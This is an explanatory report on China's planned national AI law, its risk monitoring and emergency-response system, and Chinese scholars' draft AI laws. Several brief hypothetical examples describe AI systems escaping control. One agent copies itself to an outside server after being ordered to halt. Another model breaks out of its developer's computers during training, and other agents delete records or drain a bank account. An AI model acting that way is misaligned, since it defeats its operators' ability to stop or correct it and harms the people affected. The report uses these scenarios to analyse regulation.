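# China's planned AI law and its risk warning and emergency response system, compared with European and American rules for frontier AI

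## How China makes rules for AI, and what frontier risk means

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. It governs AI through technical standards and separate rules for particular uses, most of them issued by its internet regulator. In April 2025 the Politburo, the top decision-making group of the Chinese Communist Party, called for "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems" for AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China ranked that wording among the most specific on safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. The government is also preparing a comprehensive AI law. By contrast, the European Union and a few American states have statutes with specific rules for the most capable models or their developers.

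### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT was one in late 2022 but is now far behind the best models. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from such models, chiefly through help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or through people losing control of the models. For example, someone with no laboratory training could misuse a model to get step-by-step help growing a dangerous virus.

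Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. For example, an operator might order an AI agent to halt, and the agent might copy itself to an outside server and keep running. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice is a faulty product, not a case of loss of control, because its operator can switch it off.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so they keep running even if it is ordered to close its own service. Beijing has generally supported open models, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found a first authoritative Chinese discussion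 of their dangers in a September 2025 safety framework. Defects in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can more easily turn an open model into a malicious one.

Chinese leaders have accepted much of this vocabulary abroad. In late 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks alongside the United States and the European Union, a few weeks after Xi Jinping had called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, treats the signature as weak evidence of conviction, since it created no new duties and Chinese officials also attended because they feared exclusion from international rulemaking. Usage at home is less consistent. The 2025 framework, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, also uses "loss of control" for a quite different danger, that of knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons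 reaching extremists.

### The Party and the agencies

The Communist Party leads all the state bodies that make rules for AI. Article 3 of the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which governs how China makes laws, places legislation under the Party's leadership. For example, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the Party's Central Committee approved the government's 2026 legislative plan, which includes AI legislation.

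The main bodies below it are these:

- The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature, and its Standing Committee passes most laws.
- The State Council is the cabinet, which the Premier heads and to which the ministries answer.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency and supports the building of AI infrastructure.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI.
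- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and has a hand in its technical standards and ethics rules.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. Its minister has spoken on AI, but neither DLA Piper nor The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* names it among the AI regulators.
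- TC260 is the national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity standards and much of China's AI safety guidance. It belongs to the national standards system, and Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC.

DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes the CAC as one office with two names. It is the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, and it uses its state name to make rules, issue licences and impose fines. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*.

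The CAC's treatment of the ride-hailing firm DiDi shows what this can mean for a company. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of it and suspended new user registrations. As DigiChina reads the law at the time, the share sale did not require approval. On 10 July the CAC published a draft rule that would require reviews before certain foreign listings. In 2022 it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security. This episode is probably as useful for predicting how the CAC would act in an AI emergency as the formal ranking of Chinese rules.

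### Which rules bind

Those ranks still matter, because they settle what each body may demand on paper.

| Rank | Who issues it | Does it bind? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause since January 2026 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | None specific to AI in DLA Piper's list |
| Departmental rule, usually titled "measures" or "provisions" | Ministries and the CAC, often jointly | Yes, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
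| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standardisation authority | Not by itself | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Technical guidance | TC260 or its secretariat | No | Guide to AI emergency response, 2025 |

A bill normally goes through three meetings of the Standing Committee before a vote. Two are enough if there is broad agreement on the bill, and one is enough in an emergency. Only a law can create a crime or authorize taking away a person's liberty. The State Council can issue regulations to carry out laws or to exercise its own constitutional powers.

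Ministries have much less freedom to make rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule may add to the duties of citizens or companies, or to the ministry's own powers, only if it has a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The CAC has therefore based its AI measures on statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. According to The Legal 500, the clause sets no detailed duties for companies but provides a statutory basis for later AI rules.

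There is some doubt about whether the CAC's own rules count as departmental rules. DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that some legal texts mention CAC provisions separately from departmental rules, and that the CAC is formally a Party institution. The 2023 text of the Legislation Law extends the power to make departmental rules to "bodies prescribed by law", a phrase broad enough to include the CAC. The CAC also issues opinions and notices, which are not legally enforceable when an administrative agency issues them.

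The National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones. Companies may not sell products or provide services that fall short of mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. The main recommended standard for generative AI is *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the standardisation authority. Its introduction lists support for the registration system, which public AI services must pass through, as one of its purposes. A company that ignores the standard may therefore be unable to offer its service to the public. DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud arms of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the standard, so some of the firms it covers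 also influenced its contents. It is harder to tell how strictly officials apply it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, includes a warning that fierce competition among Chinese AI companies may make the stricter parts difficult to enforce.

Technical guidance can also become a national standard. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) traces this standard from a TC260 technical document of February 2024, through a draft national standard that May, to the final text of April 2025. The technical document encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement by AI, but set no tests for them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the draft national standard omitted this passage. The final standard lists 31 risks but does not name help with building weapons or loss of control. This is only one case, but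 it is a reason for caution about the common view that TC260 guidance previews binding rules, since the final standard kept the parts about content and not those about frontier risk.

### Separate rules since 2021

China has regulated AI one use at a time, an approach The Legal 500 calls "small-incision". The CAC completed its provisions on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, and since March 2022 companies have had to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on deepfakes, which require identity checks on users, followed in January 2023, and the Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content with visible marks or data inside the file, depending on the case. Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. They require providers to watch for emotional dependence and forbid them to offer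 virtual partners or relatives to minors. For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, DLA Piper lists only guidelines, one set issued by the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT in May 2026 and another by TC260 in July.

These rules sort services by what they do and whom they reach. Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which in practice means those that could sway or organise large numbers of people, must complete a filing and a security assessment. DLA Piper finds no formal classification of AI by risk level. The generative AI measures also exclude research and development that the public cannot use. They therefore do not cover a very capable model that a company runs only in its own laboratory, although such a model could already present a frontier risk.

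### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate attack, so the translator's choice changes what a text seems to be about. The April 2025 standard has *anquan* in its Chinese title. Its drafters used "security" in the official English title, but CSET's translators preferred "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Neither word would lead an English reader to expect the first risks listed in the SAMR text, which are incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information come further down the list.

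The word "safety" can make Chinese and Western positions look closer than they are. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" between it and international thinking about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville objects in *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) that ten of the signatories also contributed to the standard that contains the political list. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave stock statements about government policy and named no programmes. The third recommended some, mixed with praise for official initiatives. A few questions to three chatbots are weak evidence, but the text of the standard supports much of Colville's argument. That text does not show, however, that the companies had only political content in mind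 when they signed.

Translating *anquan* as "security" can mislead in the other direction, because "AI security" might well make a reader think of censorship or hacking. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a major Party meeting, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan concludes from the clause's placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, though exactly which ones remained unclear. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, while the content of generative AI comes up briefly in a separate section.

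The official aim of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI (安全、可靠、可控) is also ambiguous, in both "safe" and "controllable". In Sheehan's reading, the phrase was used for years in the context of national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, with little about whether the systems themselves were safe. More recent documents add human control over the machine. "Controllable" doesn't specify who has control. It could be the state, which wants a supply of AI that no foreign government can cut off, the Party, which wants a say over what chatbots tell people, or the engineer, who needs a system to stop when told to. Only the last of these meanings concerns loss of control.

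## The national AI law China is preparing

Chinese officials promised faster work on AI legislation at least five times between March and November 2026. The government has not published a draft, so most of what outsiders know about the planned law comes from short official statements, and small changes in their wording get a lot of attention. Officials would probably need such a law before they could compel companies to take part in the system of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which China had promised earlier.

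### The call for monitoring, warning and emergency response

That promise dates from a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. At a study session, the Party's top leaders hear an expert lecture on one policy subject, and Xi Jinping then gives a speech. The only earlier session on AI was in 2018. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the official summary, Xi talked mostly about growth: high-end chips, basic software, data, computing power and how China could "win superiority" in AI. Risk took up two sentences near the end. To keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, he asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build "systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

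Xi did not specify which dangers the systems should detect. Earlier in the same speech, he called for an "autonomously controllable" base of AI hardware and software, and by "controllable" he meant independent of foreign suppliers.

A government white paper on national security followed in May 2025. According to AI Safety in China (2025), the white paper called for AI oversight and evaluation, faster legislation, different levels of control for different risks, and a rapid response when something goes wrong. It listed AI among more than 20 fields of national security but named no specific types of AI risk.

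The draft five-year plan of March 2026 added the idea of a life cycle. Its "full life-cycle risk management system for AI" covers safety monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post. A model's life cycle runs from its design and training, through release and use, to its withdrawal. A system covering all these stages would reach a powerful model while it was still in the laboratory, where the generative AI measures do not apply. The draft also included a clearer division of rights and responsibilities among developers, operators and users.

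The draft also uses "early warning" in a different sense, in a passage on the state's use of AI for "security governance". There, early warning is one of the abilities that AI is supposed to give officials who manage public security. A Chinese document that mentions AI and early warning may therefore be about dangers from AI or about using AI to detect other dangers.

Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the Chinese text as *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026). In April 2025 Xi had mentioned laws separately from monitoring, warning and response, but in Shanghai he put all four into one system. He also asked for protection against abuse and malicious use, and for AI to remain "always under human control". He added that as the technology advances faster, countries must improve their measures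 against loss of control (失控) in good time. The official summary of the 2025 session contains none of these additions.

The audience may explain part of the difference. In Shanghai, Xi was telling foreign governments what all countries should do, and China had already used the language of human control abroad in 2023. On China's own policy, he returned to the 2025 list of laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards, and to the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". The speech is good evidence that Xi will name loss of control as a danger in front of other governments, but weaker evidence that the planned law will deal with it.

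People who followed the speech in English may have missed much of this. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) kept the phrase about human control but left out the sentence on loss of control and the warning and response system. Xinhua's Chinese commentary two days later, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), quoted both. It added that the purpose of trustworthy AI was not to shackle the technology.

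On 31 July the NDRC applied the phrase to domestic policy. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a report on a technology news site, quoted the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, on the need to establish and improve the system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Jiang also wanted people to direct the development of AI and the government to respond to its effects on jobs and incomes, but did not name a body to run the system. TC260's non-binding 2025 guide to AI emergency response adds some practical detail to the idea.

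### In and out of the legislative plans

The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee each publish a legislative plan every year. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft "AI Law" for submission to the Standing Committee. Several groups of scholars then published model laws. In 2025 the State Council dropped the title and wrote only of "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". The Standing Committee's plans for 2024 and 2025 both referred to "legislative projects" on AI.

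AI Safety in China read the new wording as a step back but did not think the government had given up on a law. It based this view partly on two essays by Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the groups that wrote model laws. Zhang argued that legislative plans can change and that the approach was changing rather than stalling. In her account, China would add AI clauses to laws already under revision, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law. It would also keep issuing small, targeted rules and build up to a comprehensive law over time.

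Much of what followed fits Zhang's account. China added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law and issued separate rules on AI companions, and in August 2026 the State Council sent a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the Standing Committee. But the essays gave little reason to expect the comprehensive law to return to the State Council's priorities within a year.

In March 2026, Justice Minister He Rong promised during the NPC's annual session to speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields that year, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网). He did not commit the ministry to producing a bill.

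The 2026 plans of the State Council and the Standing Committee came out on 11 May, and *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an article in the official newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), quoted both. The State Council planned to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious, asking the bodies concerned to get on with research and drafting but leaving its own review of any bill to depend on circumstances. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that this makes AI a preparatory project. The State Council can speed up drafting, but the Standing Committee decides when to take up a bill and did not promise to do so in 2026.

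Vice Justice Minister Wu Zeng told a press conference on 27 May that the ministry would speed up legislation for the healthy development of AI, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). At the 31 July briefing, Jiang Yi also promised to speed up work on the "AI Law", using the title that the State Council had dropped in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

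*全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), a report by the People's Daily (人民日报), listed ten bills for the Standing Committee's next session, on subjects from farmland to bankruptcy, but still no AI law.

The result may not be a single statute. "Comprehensive legislation" could mean one law or several, and officials still use both terms. China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) reported that on 4 November, the day after the NDRC's latest announcement, Liu Taizong of the national prosecutor's office talked about helping to advance "legal frameworks in the AI field, such as the AI law". The most likely outcome is probably one central law with narrower laws and rules around it.

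### What the NDRC announced in November

The NDRC made that announcement on 3 November 2026 at a press conference on new sources of economic growth, where officials also discussed emerging industries and the marine economy. It was the first of a series, and the NDRC had set aside a different session for security. The speaker on AI was Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the department for innovation and high technology. 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, a report for the newspaper National Business Daily, gives Wang's answer on safety at length. The main points were these:

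| Subject | What Wang promised | What Wang left open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive law | Faster work on "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation | Text, date and lead agency |
| Other laws | Faster work on laws about data, computing power, algorithms and important uses | Which uses, and whether these will be new laws or amendments |
| Standards | Safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI | Whether they will bind, and which models they will cover |
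| Disclosure | A push for developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities | What counts as an incident, the deadline, who receives the report and any penalty |
| Transition periods | Reasonable time for companies to adapt to new rules | How long |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Trials in different fields, with procedures for entry, testing, use and exit | Which rules regulators may relax, and who pays for harm |
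| Periodic review | Regular checks on how the rules work, and changes to those that no longer fit | How often, and by whom |

Most of the legislative part was already in the State Council's May plan, including the comprehensive law and the laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Wang added the word "foundational" and spoke of the "four beams and eight pillars" of an AI legal system, a common Chinese image for the main frame of a building. Both suggest a law of general principles that leaves the details to other rules. Such a law would be quick to adapt but might have little effect until agencies wrote those rules.

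The promise of life-cycle standards is also hard to assess without knowing whether they will be mandatory. If they are only recommended and are enforced through the registration system, they might have little effect on a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

Disclosure is most directly relevant to the warning and response system because officials can hardly warn others about incidents they don't know about. According to Wang, the government will "push" (推动) companies to disclose risks, and companies are to report incidents "on their own initiative" (主动). This wording could equally describe a legal duty or a voluntary scheme.

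Much of the rest was meant to make compliance easier. Wang promised clear and predictable requirements, guidance for each industry, and assessment and certification services that would lower companies' costs. Government departments should also accept one another's checks, so that a company need not go through the same check twice.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Wang said each sandbox would have a plan prepared in advance to cushion the risks. Sandboxes work well when the trial has clear limits, for example when one hospital tests a diagnostic tool on patients who have agreed to take part. They are less suited to frontier risks, because if a model in a trial broke into outside computers, many of the people harmed would never have joined the trial.

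The idea of sandboxes also predates November. *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes the five-year plan on exploring sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision. Under trigger-based supervision, regulators largely leave a new product alone until it crosses a line they set in advance. For frontier AI, that line could be a dangerous ability, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, though Wang did not propose one.

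The harms that Wang named were mostly social: lost jobs, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots. In 周's account, Wang used the words "monitoring and early warning" only about job losses, and did not mention loss of control over AI or its use to help make weapons. These omissions shouldn't carry too much weight, because Wang had only a few minutes to answer a broad question.

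Wang came closer to addressing frontier risk in a separate answer on international cooperation. According to 财闻's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026), he said that several AI safety incidents had happened around the world that year and that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with one, which he did not identify. He called for countries to coordinate their vulnerability notices, risk warnings and responses.

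### Press accounts and missing details

Some press accounts made the announcement sound firmer than it was. The Phoenix article, which drew on Bloomberg, said China was fitting a "safety valve" to AI and described the result as one of the most comprehensive safety frameworks in the world. Wang made no such comparison. Phoenix also wrote that developers "need to" disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, whereas Zhou describes the government as pushing them to do so. The article also linked the announcement to incidents at the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang had cited the year's incidents as a reason for countries to cooperate, not as the reason for the law.

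State media, by contrast, gave the law little space. Xinhua's report, *深化拓展“人工智能+”行动 推动海洋经济高质量发展* (魏 and 邹, 2026), mentioned it in a passage on AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy, but did not mention incident reporting. The state broadcaster's report, *佳话现场丨“十五五”培育壮大新动能 政策发力点进一步明晰* (姜, 2026), covered Wang's remarks on jobs, deepfakes and mental health but did not mention the law. Neither account suggests that state editors saw the law as the main news of the day.

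The most important missing detail for frontier AI is a threshold for identifying the most capable models, such as the computing power used in training or results on tests of dangerous abilities. Without one, the law could impose the same duties on a frontier developer and a small firm with a customer-service chatbot, or lawmakers could keep everyone's duties light enough for the small firm to bear.

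The planned law's penalties also matter because, if it contains no criminal provisions, the CAC and the ministries cannot add them later in their own rules. The choice of lead agency could matter as much, since the NDRC and the CAC would probably write and enforce the detailed rules differently.

No official draft or timetable appears to have come out in the month after Wang spoke. Caixin noted on 4 November that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so a bill that arrived in early 2027 would need at least four months to pass through the usual three meetings. The committee normally publishes a draft for at least 30 days of public comment, so outsiders would first see the text well before it became law.

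### Growth, security and human control

The law's official title, which refers to the "healthy development" of AI, puts growth first, and so do many of the people who discuss it. Before Jiang Yi turned to risk in July, he praised Chinese companies for releasing open models with a trillion parameters and said that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times. The Legal Daily article on legal scholars' advice said in its headline that the law should give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development. The government also has a practical reason to avoid heavy legal obligations, since it wants AI in 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

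In a September 2026 article for a magazine that the CAC publishes, State Security Minister Chen Yixin urged China to set up a comprehensive system soon to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The first threat in that summary was political. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security".

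Chen then turned to cyberattacks. AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, so attackers need less skill and money to threaten critical infrastructure. This is a frontier risk in the usual sense of the term. Chen also warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather sensitive data, and that Chinese users leak such data by entering it into foreign AI products. The article also covered foreign limits on technology exports and the use of algorithms in war. China Daily's summary does not mention AI systems escaping their operators' control.

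Chen proposed, as a remedy, an AI security supervision platform that would monitor risks and give early warnings. This is the closest any of these officials came to describing an institution behind the 2025 phrase. He also asked for stronger security reviews and faster work on specific laws covering research, development, use and oversight.

A platform built around the threats on Chen's list would mostly monitor social media accounts, attacks on networks and data leaving the country. It might easily miss early signs of loss of control, which would appear inside a company, for example in test results or records of an AI agent's actions. One platform could handle both, but only if developers had to share that information with the government. Chen wants laws to cover research and development, which could provide a basis for requiring this, though he was mostly worried about other things.

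Xi has put the most weight on human control, though mainly before foreign audiences. In Shanghai he also urged governments not to stretch the concept of national security in AI. Two months later his security minister, Chen, applied the concept to political rumours, foreign chatbots and chip supplies. Chen also protested against technological barriers in his article, and both men seem to be objecting chiefly to foreign restrictions on China. Their objections do not seem to limit what Chinese agencies may treat as a security matter at home.

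These purposes can support the same rule. A duty to report serious incidents could reassure business customers, alert the security services to an attack and give engineers elsewhere time to check their own systems. But the purposes conflict over whether to delay the release of a profitable model, or whether to tell other countries about a flaw that the security services would like to keep secret. None of the official statements ranks the purposes for such cases.

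### What the law already provides

Until the new law arrives, the main AI provision in a national statute is Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It also commits the state to supporting the use of AI in cybersecurity.

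All of these commitments are the state's. Article 20 does not prohibit developers from training a model with dangerous abilities, or require them to test models, report incidents or shut down dangerous systems. It also sets no capability threshold and no penalty of its own for unsafe AI. Companies still have duties under other articles of the Cybersecurity Law, such as protecting their networks.

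The article may matter more as a legal basis for new duties, since agencies can cite its sentence about monitoring and supervision. The CAC could plausibly rely on that sentence for rules on how companies should assess risks. It would be a weaker basis for an order to hand over a model's parameters or stop a training run, and a comprehensive law could provide a stronger one.

The Supreme People's Court had put rules for deciding AI cases on its agenda by late May 2026, MLex reported. The court can issue interpretations that lower courts must follow, so it could settle some liability questions before the legislature acts, such as whether the model's developer, the company that offered the agent, or the customer who gave it access pays when an AI agent empties the customer's bank account. Such rules might make companies more careful, but they apply only after harm has occurred and someone has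 sued. Legislators or regulators would still have to impose any duty to test a model before release or to report an escape that harmed nobody.

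## What scholars' draft AI laws would require

Four groups of Chinese legal scholars have published draft AI laws since 2023. The drafts have no legal force, and their influence on the official text is unknown, but they are the best evidence of what the planned law might contain because some of the drafters advise policymakers. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that government advisers on AI legislation had helped to write one of the drafts.

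That draft is the Model AI Law, which a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released in August 2023 and revised in April 2024. Zhang Linghan's group published its Scholars' Proposal in March 2024. Scholars at Nanjing University released a draft in April 2026, and a team at Zhejiang University released another in September, when work on the official law had already begun.

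### The two early drafts

The first version of the Model AI Law is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, set out the Scholars' Proposal in 96 articles. The two compare as follows:

| Subject | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Proposal |
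|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing, providing and using AI in China, and abroad where this may affect China's security, public interest or people's rights | Art. 2: nearly identical |
| Regulator | Art. 12: a National AI Office | Arts. 58–59: existing departments, each in its own field, with a body to coordinate them |
| Licensing or filing | Arts. 23–24, 44: a permit before developing or providing anything on a "negative list"; filing for other products within 10 working days of launch | Arts. 49, 53: a licence only where a law or State Council regulation requires one; registration of "critical AI" within 7 working days of an official notice |
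| Most capable or critical AI | Art. 43: developers of foundation models need risk management and an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders | Arts. 50–56: critical AI needs a safety unit, a yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan; Art. 77: extra duties for "general AI" |
| Monitoring and warning | Art. 51: a task for the AI Office | Art. 63: a task for the departments, which also grade incidents and run drills |
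| Incident reporting | Art. 34: providers report security incidents | Arts. 43, 56: everyone reports major incidents; critical AI companies report all of them |
| Liability | Art. 66: developers and providers that breach their duties pay for harm unless they prove they were not at fault | Art. 85: providers that breach their duties pay; for critical AI, the provider must prove it was not at fault |
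| Highest fine | Art. 61: 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue | Art. 82: 50 million yuan or 5 per cent |
| Research and open source | No exemption | Art. 95: exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI |

Both groups proposed a state system of monitoring, warning and emergency response well before the Politburo called for one in April 2025. This is only weak evidence that the scholars influenced the Politburo, since China's Cybersecurity Law already had a chapter on the same three tasks.

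The draft from Zhou's group sets out in some detail how companies should warn each other of problems. Suppose a shop's customer service agent, built on another company's model, starts deleting customer records. Under Article 34, the company providing the agent must contain the problem, inform users and the authorities, and notify the model's developer. The developer must then investigate at once. If the fault lies in the model, the developer must warn the other companies that provide services based on it, and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved. Companies could therefore learn of a dangerous flaw without waiting for a regulator to tell them. But the draft doesn't define a security incident or set a deadline in hours or days. The Scholars' Proposal has the same two gaps, though it instructs regulators to write reporting rules.

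Zhang's group went further on frontier models. Its draft classes foundation models as critical AI if they exceed certain levels of computing power, number of parameters and scale of use, but gives no figures. Article 77 covers "general AI", which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in many fields. Today's leading chatbots would arguably qualify. Developers of general AI would have to use "value alignment", which means training a model to act in line with human values. They would also have to test the model's safety regularly, in proportion to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the government. The article sets no pass mark, so it is unclear what result would oblige a developer to hold a model back.

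The Model AI Law has no comparable article on testing by capability. It does require providers of AI on the negative list to ensure that people can take over at any time while the system runs on its own. This is close to a rule against loss of control, but it applies to products and services in operation, and a model could also escape during training.

### A permit before development or registration afterwards

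The drafts disagree most about when a company needs the state's permission. One example is a company that plans to train a model much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws.

The Model AI Law would require the company to get a permit before it started, if such models were on the negative list. The AI Office would decide what goes on the list, based on how important the AI is to the economy and society and how much damage could follow if someone attacked, stole or misused it. The applicant would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had an emergency plan suited to the risks. The office would have 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10 days.

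Such a permit system would let the state stop a dangerous project before the model existed. It would also require officials to judge a model from plans and paperwork, and companies to apply again whenever a technical improvement changed the risks. A developer that improves its models every two months could spend most of the year waiting for permits. According to MLex, the second version kept the negative list, so Zhou's group had not dropped the idea by April 2024.

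Under the Scholars' Proposal, the same company could usually train its model without approval. It would have to assess the risks before offering the model to customers, and register once officials designated the model as critical AI. Regulators would then have real test results to review, and companies would lose less time. But officials might first hear of the model when it went on sale. If the model broke out of the company's computers during training, officials would probably have no record of it, and the company could argue that the work was exempt as scientific research. The draft does not define research or open source.

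The open-source exemption leaves a similar gap. A company that released a frontier model as free open source would owe no yearly assessment and no incident reports for it, even though this is the only form of release a developer cannot take back. A separate clause in Article 90 would also exempt the company from joint liability if it knew that someone was using the model illegally and did nothing. The law would presumably still cover a paid online service running the same model.

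### The two drafts from 2026

The Nanjing group's draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier drafts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The drafters call it a "basic law", and Article 2 leaves the details to later rules. In 2025, its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for a basic law alongside three separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector.

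Article 25 of the Nanjing draft bans certain uses of AI, including terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Article 26 lists high-risk activities, such as using AI in critical infrastructure, courts or hospitals. It also covers AI that could cause systemic risk through abilities such as mass dissemination, deepfakes or "social mobilization", which mostly involve spreading information and influencing people. The newsletter's summary does not list hacking or biology skills among these abilities, though an attack on a power station would fall under critical infrastructure.

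Articles 29 to 36 divide duties among developers, providers, deployers and users, and Articles 37 to 42 give rights to people affected by AI. The summary does not mention licences, incident reports, fines or exemptions for open models.

The Zhejiang draft is as long as the early ones, with 99 articles in eight chapters. Red Star News (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, reported that the team released it on 24 September after cutting it down from 174 articles over five rounds of revision. The drafters visited more than 20 companies and talked to ministries. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), published on 16 October, said that the draft responds to companies' objections about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

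Its central idea comes from Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for digital law. Sun told Red Star News that the risk of AI comes less from how powerful a machine is than from a mismatch between three things:

- **Capability** (能) is what the system can do by itself. It has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously, and depends partly on which tools the system may use and how long it can run.
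- **Cognition** (智) is how reliable the system is. It also has four levels, based on accuracy, the ability to notice and correct errors, limits on behaviour and whether a person can take over.
- **Task** (事) is what people give the system to do, and its impact can be low, general or high. The draft presumes a high impact for tasks that involve life and health, personal freedom, public safety or large numbers of people, among other things.

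An AI agent that can work alone for days but often misses its own errors might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for running a water plant. Sun would move a poorly performing system to easier tasks instead of scrapping it. Some uses would be illegal at every level. Companies would have to assess a particular version of a system for a particular use and setting, and reassess it when the system or the task changed.

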